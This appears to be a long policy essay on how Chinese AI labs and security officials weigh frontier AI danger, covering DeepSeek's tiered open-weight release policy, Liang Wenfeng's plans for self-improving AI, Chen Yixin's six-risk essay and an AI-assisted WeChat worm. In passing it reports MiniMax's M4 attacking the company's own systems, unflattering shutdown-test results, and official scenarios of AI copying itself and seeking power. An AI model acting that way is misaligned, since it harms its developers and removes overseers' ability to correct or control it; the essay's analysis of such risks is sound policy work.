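More surprisingly, Liang described his plans for self-improving AI without mentioning danger. In his account, AI progresses in stages. Models first learned to reason in steps and then to act as agents. The next stage is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning on the job as a new employee does. After that, a model could research and build its own successor. Liang expected this to be gradual, with no critical point, but also "non-linear", because each model would speed up work on the next. DeepSeek already wanted its models to be useful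 to its own researchers first and to customers second. Robots would come last, because by then the models could do most of the design work and, as he put it, the staff would not need to work overtime.

Four months later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the same process as a reason to slow down. If AI increasingly builds the next AI, developers have less time to check each version before a stronger one replaces it. Liang had treated it as a plan to save labour. He had also said that a model able to learn continually could replace everybody's employees, and he treated this too as a measure of progress. Six months before that, Chen had seen it as a social problem.

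Liang mentioned the state only once. When an investor asked whether DeepSeek could model itself on Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, Liang replied that DeepSeek had to support itself because "the government won't give me a single cent", in Momentum Works' translation. ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally, given the Party's power over a small company, and thinks Liang wanted to reassure investors about financial discipline, which fits the context. He was talking about subsidies, so the remark doesn't rule out a state fund buying shares or officials giving orders.

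### Did he say anything about a destructive model?

Nothing in the full Chinese text treats a destructive model as a national-security matter or as one for the government to decide, and the word *anquan* (safety or security) does not appear. The risks Liang discusses are the commercial risk of buying servers and the chance that staff will leave, which he calls the company's greatest risk. The host warns the audience that some of what they have heard is sensitive, and gives the number of chips as an example.

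The closest thing to an exception is a garbled exchange about targets. An investor asks how DeepSeek should divide its researchers between continual learning and catching up with two things, which the software transcribed as "MILES" or "MIS" and as "Office". These are more likely to be Anthropic's Mythos and Opus, and elsewhere another investor asks whether a future DeepSeek model would match "O4.7". Momentum Works takes the first to be Miles, a training framework that it attributes to DeepSeek, but a company does not need to catch up with its own tool. If the Anthropic reading is right, Liang said that reaching Opus was a fairly certain goal and that reaching Mythos was only a hope.

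If so, Liang was discussing the model that had alarmed security officials. This was about six weeks after its preview, and he spoke of it only as a standard to reach. He also mentioned a large unreleased model that was still well ahead of DeepSeek's, and attributed the gap to its size. Nobody on the call asked what such a model could do to a bank, or whether DeepSeek would publish one.

ChinaTalk wrote that the dangers of AGI "never come up" in the conversation, and the text confirms this. A sensitive passage could have been removed, since someone did mask Zhipu's name, but an editor worried about politics would surely have cut the line about noncompliant chips first. ChinaTalk's suggestion that Liang may be less worried than others about the consequences of the race has less support, because people selling shares rarely dwell on how their product could cause a disaster, and the investors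 chose most of the topics in the last hour.

### A DeepSeek researcher on the arms race

Liu Shengyu, who writes the low-level code that runs DeepSeek's models on chips, took a more anxious view in a personal essay published in September, after the release of V4.1 Flash. Liu expected AI to do this coding equally well within six months or a year. Liu argued that slowing DeepSeek down would achieve nothing because other companies' models would advance anyway, and concluded, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (Zhang's translation in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026).

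Liu most feared concentrated control of AI. The essay describes a bad future in which a few companies hold the best AI and everyone else has only feeble versions. Liu trusted neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply, and wrote, with admitted exaggeration, that Anthropic alone having it would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post drew more than 100,000 views in two days, according to 박 (2026), *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격*. Liu then added that the essay's purpose had not been to attack Anthropic and that the views were personal.

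Amodei had just proposed slowing frontier development, while also arguing that American companies should not slow so much that Chinese ones caught up, which helps explain the anger. SecurityLab's *Гитлер с атомной бомбой* (2026) points out that this can look to a Chinese engineer like an attempt to freeze the American lead. Liu's essay mixes all three senses of security, treating AI as dangerous enough to compare with the bomb, as an asset that too few people may own, and as something to release openly to avoid depending on an American company. Open release addresses only the last two worries, because if a model can do damage on the scale of a weapon, giving it to everyone spreads the danger too.

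### Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba

Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, made the most direct argument about danger. In an internal memo that Bloomberg saw, Tang wrote that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. According to The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, the memo came shortly after Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models. Such limits would go against Tang's position.

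The usual argument for this view is that many users find flaws faster than a small team working in secret. But finding flaws helps only when defenders can act on them, and there may be no quick fix against a biological weapon. Zhipu also had a commercial reason to make the argument, since free weights had spread its models around the world. In August, the company delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. That is compatible with Tang's memo, but by delaying, Zhipu conceded that immediate openness is not always the safest choice.

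MiniMax's message varies with the speaker and audience. Xue (2026), a vice-president of the company, told the Shanghai Forum that its slogan was "Intelligence with Everyone" and that it wanted to share intelligence with users around the world, which presents AI as an asset to offer customers. MiniMax's complaints about scarce computing power concern dependence, while its account of M4 attacking the company's own systems concerns danger. No other Chinese lab has described its own model in such alarming terms, but MiniMax presented the attack as a problem it could handle itself.

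Moonshot has treated danger as an engineering problem to be handled by filtering the training data. When the earlier Kimi K3 came out in July, outsiders, not Moonshot, raised the question of the state's role. In *Kimi and Xi*, three ChinaTalk writers discussed whether Beijing had any way to catch a model like Mythos before a lab published its weights. In Moonshot's technical account, the company decides whether to publish.

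Qwen4-Max's danger and its value as an asset are both reasons for Alibaba to keep it closed, so the company does not need to say which mattered more. Commercial aims have shaped Chinese open releases from the start. Stanford HAI, a university institute, compared four Chinese families of open-weight models and found that their developers prioritised efficiency and easy adaptation, and had various plans for earning revenue from the models' popularity.

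### Why so little about danger?

Some of the reticence has nothing to do with danger. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* observes that Chinese AI founders tend to avoid the media and concentrate on building models. Liang is reclusive even by that standard, which explains the lack of interviews but cannot explain the private meeting, where he talked freely for hours.

It seems more likely that Liang did not connect rising capability with danger, or did not think investors needed to hear about it, than that he thought serious danger was a long way off. In May 2026 the latter would have been a reasonable view of DeepSeek's own models, which Liang said were one to two years behind the American ones. Concordia AI's later tests of V4 Pro pointed the same way. Liang also expected change to come gradually, but he did not think that powerful AI was distant. He told the investors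 that Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones for current kinds of agent work within the year, and he wanted to cut the overall lag to six months or even three. Since he expected this and was working towards AI that builds its own successors, he cannot have been relying on slow progress to keep things safe.

The labs may instead leave security to the state. Speaking out is risky in China. Liu broke off a passage about communism and rising living standards, remarking that it might not get past the censors. Beijing's position is also hard to predict, because the government wants both openness and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that open releases have continued despite predictions since January 2025 of a forced move to closed models. A founder who called an open model a threat to national security might prompt such a restriction.

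This explains public caution better than it explains the May meeting. Liang told investors there about noncompliant chips, a disclosure that could cause DeepSeek far more trouble than a sentence about cyberattacks. Chen raised AI's effect on jobs at a government-organised conference and gave companies the role of defender, so AI risk is not a forbidden subject either. If Liang believed that the government should decide what happens to a destructive model, he could have said so safely at the meeting, and investors would have had good reason to want to know.

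The two explanations probably apply to different settings. Fear of officials and a habit of privacy can explain much of what the labs leave out in public. The transcript suggests that, in private, neither Liang nor his investors considered danger when they thought about the business in May. That was before Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 and the worm threatened WeChat, so his silence then is weak evidence of what he thinks now.

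## How do Chinese labs decide what is safe to release?

The labs mostly decide for themselves. DeepSeek has the most detailed published rules. Its main test is whether a model is less dangerous than the best one people can already download. If it is, DeepSeek can publish the weights under its ordinary procedures. Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba have decided model by model. Between them, they have delayed the release of weights, removed training data, held back particular abilities and kept a flagship model's weights unreleased.

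### From general promises to red lines

In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drafted by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect their data and infrastructure, and tell the public more about what the models can do. Chinese models were catching up fast at the time. DeepSeek and Moonshot had just released open-source reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

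The commitments set no level of danger at which a company had to stop, and companies often kept test results private. In September 2025 DIGITIMES relayed a *South China Morning Post* report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its systems for frontier risks. The evaluation's scope and timing remained unknown. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore non-profit, contrasted this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which regularly publish risk assessments, partly because doing so helps them raise money.

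Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI tried to supply the missing thresholds in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The first version, from July 2025, sets red lines for risks that a developer should not accept whatever the benefit of release, and yellow lines as earlier warnings. Developers can release a model as normal if it is below both lines. If it crosses a yellow line, they should add safeguards and control access, and if it crosses a red line, they should suspend deployment or even development. To judge whether a model crosses a line, evaluators consider what it can do, who might misuse it and where it will run. Where it runs matters because the same ability is more dangerous in a model anyone can download than in one offered through a monitored service.

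DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of this framework, according to ChinaTechNews. The framework is voluntary. The thresholds are also becoming less hypothetical. In August 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced that risk indices on the consultancy's monitoring platform had risen severalfold as "multiple models cross key threshold".

### DeepSeek's policy, step by step

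On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page "AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary" in its website's Transparency Center. The policy covers risks from what DeepSeek calls "high-impact dual-use" capabilities (IT之家, *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, 2026). DeepSeek sorts these risks into four areas: cyberattack, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself.

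According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the evaluators ask three questions in order in each area: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given channel can reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) illustrates the second question by distinguishing a model that can deceive people but has no inclination to do so from one that has both the ability and the inclination. This distinction matters more for loss of control than for misuse, because a hacker who misuses a model supplies the intention, and it then makes little difference whether the model would have attacked a bank unprompted.

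The third question has different answers for a hosted service and for published weights, so each needs its own approval. DeepSeek turns off its server-side filters when it tests candidates for open release, but the model keeps its trained-in refusals, so the test does not cover the worst case. Press accounts of the policy do not mention any test with those refusals removed.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading hosted models, and gives it a tier in each risk area.

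- **L1:** The model is below the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can offer it as a hosted service and publish the weights once it passes the applicable safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading hosted ones. Before publishing the weights, DeepSeek must analyse the risk against its red lines, apply safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), consider releasing in stages, and get explicit approval from its ethics committee.
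- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading hosted models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin, which it must document internally. The committee must approve this too.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 shows why the tiers are separate for each area, since a single overall ranking could have hidden its cyber ability, which mattered most. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model scored 42.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, behind older Grok and Claude models. Yet CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

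程 describes DeepSeek's L1 test as a comparison of assessed risk, while 刘 describes it as a comparison of capability. The difference could change a model's tier, because safeguards could lower the tier only if the test compares risk. In that case, a model that hacks as well as the best open model but refuses more often might count as L1, even though users of the weights can remove the refusals.

In the red-line analysis, DeepSeek separately assesses whether the harm would be unacceptable in itself, however the model compares with others. For each hazard, it records the severity, the likelihood, and the uncertainty and its sources. It also records the release's marginal contribution to the risk, which is what the model adds to what people can already get, and its cumulative contribution, which concerns how releases add up. The safety margin required at L3 is the gap between the red line and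 the risk that remains after safeguards.

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement here, sets no numerical limits and does not promise to publish the full analysis of the margin. Outsiders may therefore learn that the experts found a margin, but not how wide it is or what evidence they used.

DeepSeek says it will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

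Chinese rules already require many research organisations to have an ethics committee. DeepSeek's has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and DeepSeek can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of the teams that manage releases. The committee itself combines safety and release interests, since it includes people from product and operations.

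Each release comes with a model card, in which DeepSeek must confirm that it followed the policy, summarise the test results and give its reasons for publishing. The licence and terms of use are supposed to cover the four kinds of harm. This is weak protection, particularly because DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the permissive MIT licence. After release, DeepSeek monitors press coverage and research about its models and accepts reports of problems through a public contact channel. It also promises to guard unreleased weights against theft, which would bypass the procedure.

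### A worked example

Suppose DeepSeek scores a new model out of 100 in two areas. The numbers below are invented, and a real assessment would involve many tests and a good deal of judgement.

| Area | Best open-weight model | Best hosted model | DeepSeek's new model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 55 | 80 | 40 | L1 |
| Cyber | 60 | 85 | 70 | L2 |
| Cyber, after a rival publishes stronger weights | 75 | 85 | 70 | L1 |

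The new model is weaker in biology than one that anybody can download, so DeepSeek only needs to do its standard assessment for that domain. In cyber, however, the model would give the public a capability it does not already have. DeepSeek cannot release the biological knowledge while withholding the hacking skill, because both are in the same weights, so the L2 conditions apply to the whole release. DeepSeek carries out the red-line analysis and sends the case to the committee.

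Suppose the committee delays its decision, and a month later a rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 75 in cyber. DeepSeek's model is unchanged and still scores 70, but it is now L1, so it no longer requires the extra analysis or the committee's approval.

A model's tier can also fall without any new open release. If DeepSeek's model scored 86 in cyber, just above the best hosted model, it would be L3. If an American company then launched a hosted model that scored 95, DeepSeek's would drop to L2. DeepSeek would no longer need the documented margin that L3 requires before publishing, even if the American model were behind strict filters and the public had gained no free access to such an ability.

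### What the moving standard allows

The comparison makes sense for a single release, but an L1 model can still be dangerous in absolute terms. Kimi K3.1 Pro is roughly as capable as Mythos 5 at cyberattacks, so a DeepSeek model almost as capable as Kimi would be L1 if Kimi were the reference point.

If every lab adopted this rule, the most capable model already released would set the threshold for all of them. Only a model that exceeded it would get the stricter review, and other labs could then release models up to the new level without that review. Open-weight models set new records in cyber four times between June and November 2026, so the threshold can rise quickly.

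The L2 band is as wide as the gap between open and hosted models, which in cyber is roughly four to seven months. A model near the top of L2 could therefore become L1 in about half a year while DeepSeek waited. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes AISI's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before frontier cyber abilities may become available without safeguards. DeepSeek could give defenders a little more time by holding back an L3 model, but any rival could still cut that time short.

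Two parts of the policy could limit this drift. DeepSeek must record a release's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one, and its refusal to proceed when the remaining risk is unacceptable presumably covers L1 models too. Their effect depends on how strictly staff apply them. Requiring a red-line analysis for every open release, including L1, would be a firmer protection. It would mean more work for DeepSeek, but a rival's mistake would no longer automatically lower the standard.

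### Government, auditors and incidents

As far as press accounts show, DeepSeek's policy does not mention national security and leaves release decisions to the company, with no role for the government. It describes danger in terms of harm to society. Officials may still have a say, since the state's legal powers do not depend on a company's policy. The published document is a summary, and DeepSeek may have fuller internal rules.

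Outside evaluators have a small role under DeepSeek's rules. Model cards must include the results of any external tests, and outside experts may advise the committee. But the accounts don't describe an auditor who checks whether DeepSeek has followed its rules, or any requirement to commission an outside test before release.

DeepSeek has a way to receive incident reports, so a bank that discovered attackers had used a DeepSeek model could tell the company. But the accounts describe no duty for DeepSeek to report such incidents to a regulator, other banks or the public.

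### MiniMax, Moonshot and the others

MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the general release of its M4 model and said it would provide them separately to a limited set of "compliant domestic research institutions", according to Ma. The restricted capabilities probably include some of the code-breaking and hacking skills that MiniMax observed during training, although Ma's article does not list them.

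Anthropic limited its release of Mythos to organisations that could repair their own systems, while MiniMax has chosen only Chinese researchers. The article does not name their institutions or explain what rules they must follow, and the description would cover both university cryptographers and a laboratory that develops attacks for the state. By limiting access to domestic institutions, MiniMax treats the abilities as a national asset as well as a danger.

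How well the restriction works depends on where MiniMax applies it. On a hosted service, the company can filter requests and check who is asking. If it publishes the weights, it would have to weaken the ability itself, and others might restore that ability with further training. Moonshot's filtering of K3.1 Pro's training data shows how much of an ability can survive an attempt to weaken it. Publishing one model and keeping a separate, more capable one private would be safer, and MiniMax already has a separate internal model for cryptography research.

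Ma adds that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have "reportedly" disclosed new restrictions to curb misuse, but gives no details. Moonshot's data filtering and Alibaba's similar step with Qwen4-Max, whose weights it also kept closed, are better documented. The evidence for Tencent is thin, since it comes from a single sentence in state media. ByteDance has a new safety department, according to an October headline in Concordia AI's newsletter, but it mostly keeps its models closed and so has fewer irreversible decisions to make.

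Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks as a safeguard, to give defenders a head start. It also announced a programme in which the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software could have a GLM model scan their code for bugs. Axios quotes the company as writing that an open world "must also have an open shield." Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. The head start is useful, but two weeks is very little time to find bugs, fix them and distribute the repairs across thousands of organisations.

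### Who checks the labs?

Outsiders have tested several Chinese models, but none of the published arrangements lets an independent evaluator stop a release. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro, but the assessment came out about three months after the model, too late to inform the decision to release it.

Concordia AI also helped write the framework that DeepSeek refers to for its red lines. Concordia's unflattering results on shutdown tests suggest that it was not lenient with a client. Even so, DeepSeek relies on the same small consultancy for part of its standard and for the main outside check on its models. A second evaluator would make the arrangement more reliable.

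A gap between launching a hosted model and publishing its weights gives others a chance to test it. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI wrote their joint assessment while the weights were still unpublished, but there is no sign that Moonshot made publication depend on their findings. A staged release could become a real check if the gap were longer and the developer promised to consider outside results.

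### When safety conflicts with commercial interest

Nobody yet knows whether the labs will follow these policies when doing so hurts their business. 刘 raises this doubt about companies' self-imposed commitments in general, and DeepSeek's recent models have hardly tested its own policy. Concordia AI placed V4 Pro below the best open-weight model in every risk area, which would make it L1 in all of them. The policy will start to matter if DeepSeek closes the gap with the American labs, as Liang told investors he wanted to do.

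DeepSeek would then have commercial reasons both to release its weights and to withhold them. Openness has helped Chinese labs find users abroad. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists three reasons for American companies to choose Chinese open-weight models: they cost less, run on the customer's own hardware and have proved useful in security work. A lab that withholds the weights of its best model loses some of this popularity but becomes the model's only seller, as Alibaba is with Qwen4-Max. Withholding weights therefore does not prove that a lab is making a sacrifice for safety.

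A better test would be whether the committee turned down a model that DeepSeek expected to profit from publishing, but no such case is public. The moving standard would also make a refusal hard to sustain. If Moonshot published a stronger model a few weeks later, DeepSeek would have lost customers in exchange for a short delay, and its own rules would then place the withheld model in L1.

The main controls also come quite late, when DeepSeek decides whether to release a finished model. If DeepSeek builds the self-improving AI that Liang described to investors, some of the danger would arise inside the company before release. The accounts of the policy contain little about internal use beyond protecting the weights.

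### Comparison with OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts from fixed descriptions of dangerous abilities. In cyber, for example, a model reaches the "High" level if it removes an important bottleneck to large-scale attacks, such as by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A rival's release does not change whether a model meets that description. This is the clearest difference from DeepSeek's tiers, under which a model can become easier to publish without becoming any less dangerous.

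OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, provided it says so publicly and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also polices itself, with an internal safety group making recommendations and the company's leadership making the decisions.

OpenAI has gone further in testing open weights. Before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and measured what they could do. This is much closer to what a determined attacker would do than switching off a filter. OpenAI also compared the results with existing open-weight models, so it too considered what its release would add. DeepSeek could use the same test without giving up its tiers.

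American labs have also stopped work earlier in the process. In November, OpenAI said it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, as 刘 reports. METR (2025), an American evaluation group, hosts a safety framework on its website with sections on independent external evaluators, readiness for serious incidents and reports on the risks of internal use. Judging by press accounts, DeepSeek's summary has no equivalent to the section on internal-use reports and only partial equivalents to the other two.

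### The case for the Chinese approach

Supporters see the new policies as evidence that openness and caution can coexist. The Beijing academic Liu Wei told the *Global Times* that the labs were setting "stricter release thresholds for frontier systems" without abandoning open source. This view has some merit, because a year earlier the only public evidence that DeepSeek tested for such risks was an anonymous report. Now anyone can compare DeepSeek's next release with written conditions and ask why a model card leaves something out.

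Tiers also have support outside China. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight AI, explores a path between full openness and full closure, including tiered release. It emphasises how irreversible a release is. This supports DeepSeek's separate approval for weights, since a wrong decision at L2 or L3 would be much harder to correct than one about a hosted service.

Expert judgement also has advantages over numerical limits. Benchmarks become outdated within months, and developers can learn to score just below a fixed number. A committee can consider abilities that nobody had thought to measure. But the case for expert judgement is strongest when outsiders can read the committee's reasoning, and DeepSeek has not fully promised that they can.

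The strongest practical argument for releasing these models comes from defenders who have used them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, said it used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests. Lawfare quotes an account from a company that used a self-hosted open-weight model during an attack. The company said it did in hours what would usually take days, without having to send sensitive data outside its own systems. GLM-5.2 set a cyber record among open-weight models when it came out, so it would have been at least L2 under DeepSeek's rules. If a committee had blocked its release, attackers would not have gained a new tool, but those defenders would have had no model that worked. Releasing such a model to defenders first, for months instead of two weeks, would keep more of the benefit,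 though the lab would have to decide who counts as a defender.

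## How do Chinese security officials describe the danger?

Chinese security officials put threats to Communist Party rule first and cyberattacks second, and the models they have singled out by name are American. The fullest statement is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. It lists six risks but does not include loss of control over AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has warned about that risk since 2024, and President Xi Jinping now talks about it too.

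### Chen Yixin's essay

State Security Minister Chen Yixin's essay came out on 13 September in *Zhongguo Wangxin*, the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Caixin republished it that evening in *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026). *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a rare official article of its kind.

Chen starts with opportunity, calling AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" in Cowhig's translation (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). Chen then sets out Xi's guidance in eight points. The first treats AI as a strategic industry, and the second makes innovation the driving force and security the baseline. The risks come next, in the following order in the Chinese text carried by 金融界 (*中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战*, 2026).

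1. AI affects political security. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply, which Chen counts as "cognitive warfare" against China.
2. AI transforms cyberattack and defence. Chen treats Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new phase, in which attackers find flaws on an industrial scale and AI fights AI.
3. AI makes spying and leaks easier. Foreign intelligence services use it to gather and sift data, while careless Chinese users put sensitive material into foreign AI products. Chen adds that open-source agents, such as the "Lobster" tool that took off in early 2026, can let outsiders control a device.
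4. Monopoly distorts the development of technology. Chen accuses "relevant countries" of using trade blacklists, export controls and closed-source ecosystems to hold others back in the name of national security.
5. AI disrupts social governance. Algorithms are opaque, nobody knows who answers for an automated decision, and the law lags behind.
6. AI changes war. Chen cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, where AI helped to combine intelligence and identify targets.

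The list mixes different meanings of security. The fourth risk is a complaint about dependence. The sixth could be an argument for building military AI as much as a warning about it, since Chen concludes that whoever has the more precise algorithms will hold the initiative on the battlefield. None of the six risks is about biological or chemical weapons.

Political security comes first because of Party doctrine. Xi's "overall national security outlook", introduced in 2014, treats political security, meaning the Party's rule and the socialist system, as the foundation of every other kind. Chen's earlier essay, *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, marked the doctrine's tenth anniversary and also called for more technological self-reliance and better defences against sanctions. His ministry runs the secret police as well as foreign intelligence, and a minister in that post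 would probably put political security first whatever the technology. The order is therefore poor evidence that he considers a deepfake more harmful than an attack on the power grid.

Chen does give one reason specific to AI, the scale of its use. By June 2026 more than 500 million people in China used AI products, which processed over 140 trillion tokens a day. That is about 280,000 tokens per user a day, far more than anyone reads, so businesses and automated agents must account for most of it. China would have trouble picking out a hostile campaign in that much text.

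The second risk is more relevant to frontier models. Chen wrote that "some countries and organizations" can now find flaws in bulk, link them into an attack and carry out complex hacking tasks, and that this puts China's critical infrastructure in serious danger. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used Mythos or GPT-5.5-Cyber against China. Chen also did not mention China's own offensive hacking, which Beijing routinely denies.

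Chen was describing what AI models could do, and Western governments agreed with him about that. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. By mid-September reports of software flaws had reached record levels, according to Martin, but attacks had not risen in proportion.

Chen's remedies are mostly administrative. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he called for stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and faster work on laws covering AI from research to use. He also wanted more research on chips and basic software, but the proposals listed do not include building less capable models.

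### How the official language got here

In 2018, years before Mythos, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, to study and prevent AI's potential risks in order to protect "the people's interests and national security". Officials still quote the line. *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), a June *People's Daily* article, used it to support the claim that AI had become a "key variable" in national security.

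The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which China launched in October of that year, was the first of these texts to mention misuse by violent groups, in general terms. It asked countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs. It also opposed using a lead in AI to manipulate opinion in other countries or interfere in their politics, the concern Chen later put first.

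The first AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document written under the CAC's direction and released in September 2024, describes more specific dangers. According to a summary by Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, the framework treats some risks as inherent in the technology, such as bias, tampering and models that nobody can explain, and traces others to data, computing infrastructure and supply chains. It sorts the risks of using AI by whether they affect networks, the physical world, people's beliefs or ethics. Among the physical risks, it warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

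The same document contained China's first explicit loss-of-control scenario in an AI safety framework. In that scenario, which the document said could not be ruled out, a future AI obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. The September 2025 version made the scenario more sudden, starting it with an unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and added preventing loss of control to the framework's principles. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

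These forecasts about future systems appeared in non-binding guidance. The language became more practical in May 2026, when the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The agencies asked developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and said users should keep the final say over its decisions. They also listed "operational loss of control" as a risk, which could include an agent deleting the wrong files as well as a bid for power.

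Xi's own emphasis changed over the same period. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he talked mainly about mobilising the country's resources, self-reliance and putting AI to use, as Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reported. In July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. He also asked countries to oppose both stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security above another's. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) took this to be aimed at technological barriers that hold back developing countries.

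The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, covers AI under both development and security. Wu Dong, the CAC's chief engineer, said in November 2025 that China would keep AI development a priority throughout the period (Li, 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*). Chen tied his essay to the plan's section on modernising the national security system.

Two weeks before Chen's essay, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, gave a different list of five dangers, according to 钛媒体's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The first was flaws in the technology that developers cannot fully remove. The second was jumps in capability that overturn existing ideas of security and bring a risk of "extreme" loss of control. The fifth was technological hegemony. Wang did not list political security separately.

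The day after Chen's essay appeared, the CAC released a third version of its framework, which has more on agents and robots and includes loss of control as a core risk. Chen's list is therefore not the Chinese government's complete view. Because the CAC supervises products, it is more likely than the MSS, which looks for enemies, to notice a product that fails without an enemy's involvement.

### The WeChat worm

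On 8 September, five days before Chen's essay, the American security company Calif demonstrated what he described. Its researchers had found a flaw in the part of WeChat that handles voice calls. With help from AI, they built an attack on it in about two days and turned the attack into a worm in another week, according to Calif's *WeWorm* (2026).

In the demonstration, an Android phone called an iPhone and took over its WeChat account while the iPhone was still ringing. The iPhone then did the same to a second Android phone. The victims did not have to answer or touch anything. The attacker had to be on the victim's friend list, but once the worm had taken over one account, it could spread to that person's friends.

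Calif had told Tencent about the flaw in July. Tencent fixed it on its own servers, so users did not need to update anything, and said it had no evidence that criminals had exploited it, according to 凤凰网's *美国安全公司用AI发现微信内核存在严重漏铜* (2026). Nobody released the worm, but Capelouto (2026), in *US firm alerts WeChat to AI hacking tool*, called the flaw "potentially devastating", which fairly describes the harm it might have caused.

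The flaw mattered to officials because WeChat and its Chinese version had about 1.44 billion monthly accounts in June, and people use the app for payments, shopping and work as well as messages. A worm that controls accounts could empty users' wallets or send them false emergency notices from their relatives' accounts. The usual advice about suspicious links doesn't help when the victim does nothing wrong. A small team found the flaw, and Calif estimates that such a worm used to take a larger team months but that AI can now do most of the work.

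ChinaTechNews' *AI-Built "WeWorm" Threat Exposed as Tencent Patches WeChat Vulnerability* (2026) reported that the disclosure drew a response from Beijing. The disclosure probably did not prompt Chen's essay, because his six risks do not mention WeChat and a minister's article in an official magazine usually takes longer than five days to prepare. But officials may have known earlier, because Chinese rules require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The case made Chen's second risk much easier to believe. It also showed a limit to that risk, because the defenders had a month or more to act and the repair reached everyone at once.

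### Why did Beijing reject a slowdown?

That same month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower frontier development, and other leading American labs supported a coordinated slowdown. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that Beijing dismissed these calls while issuing its own warnings. The state-run *Global Times* called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War" tactic.

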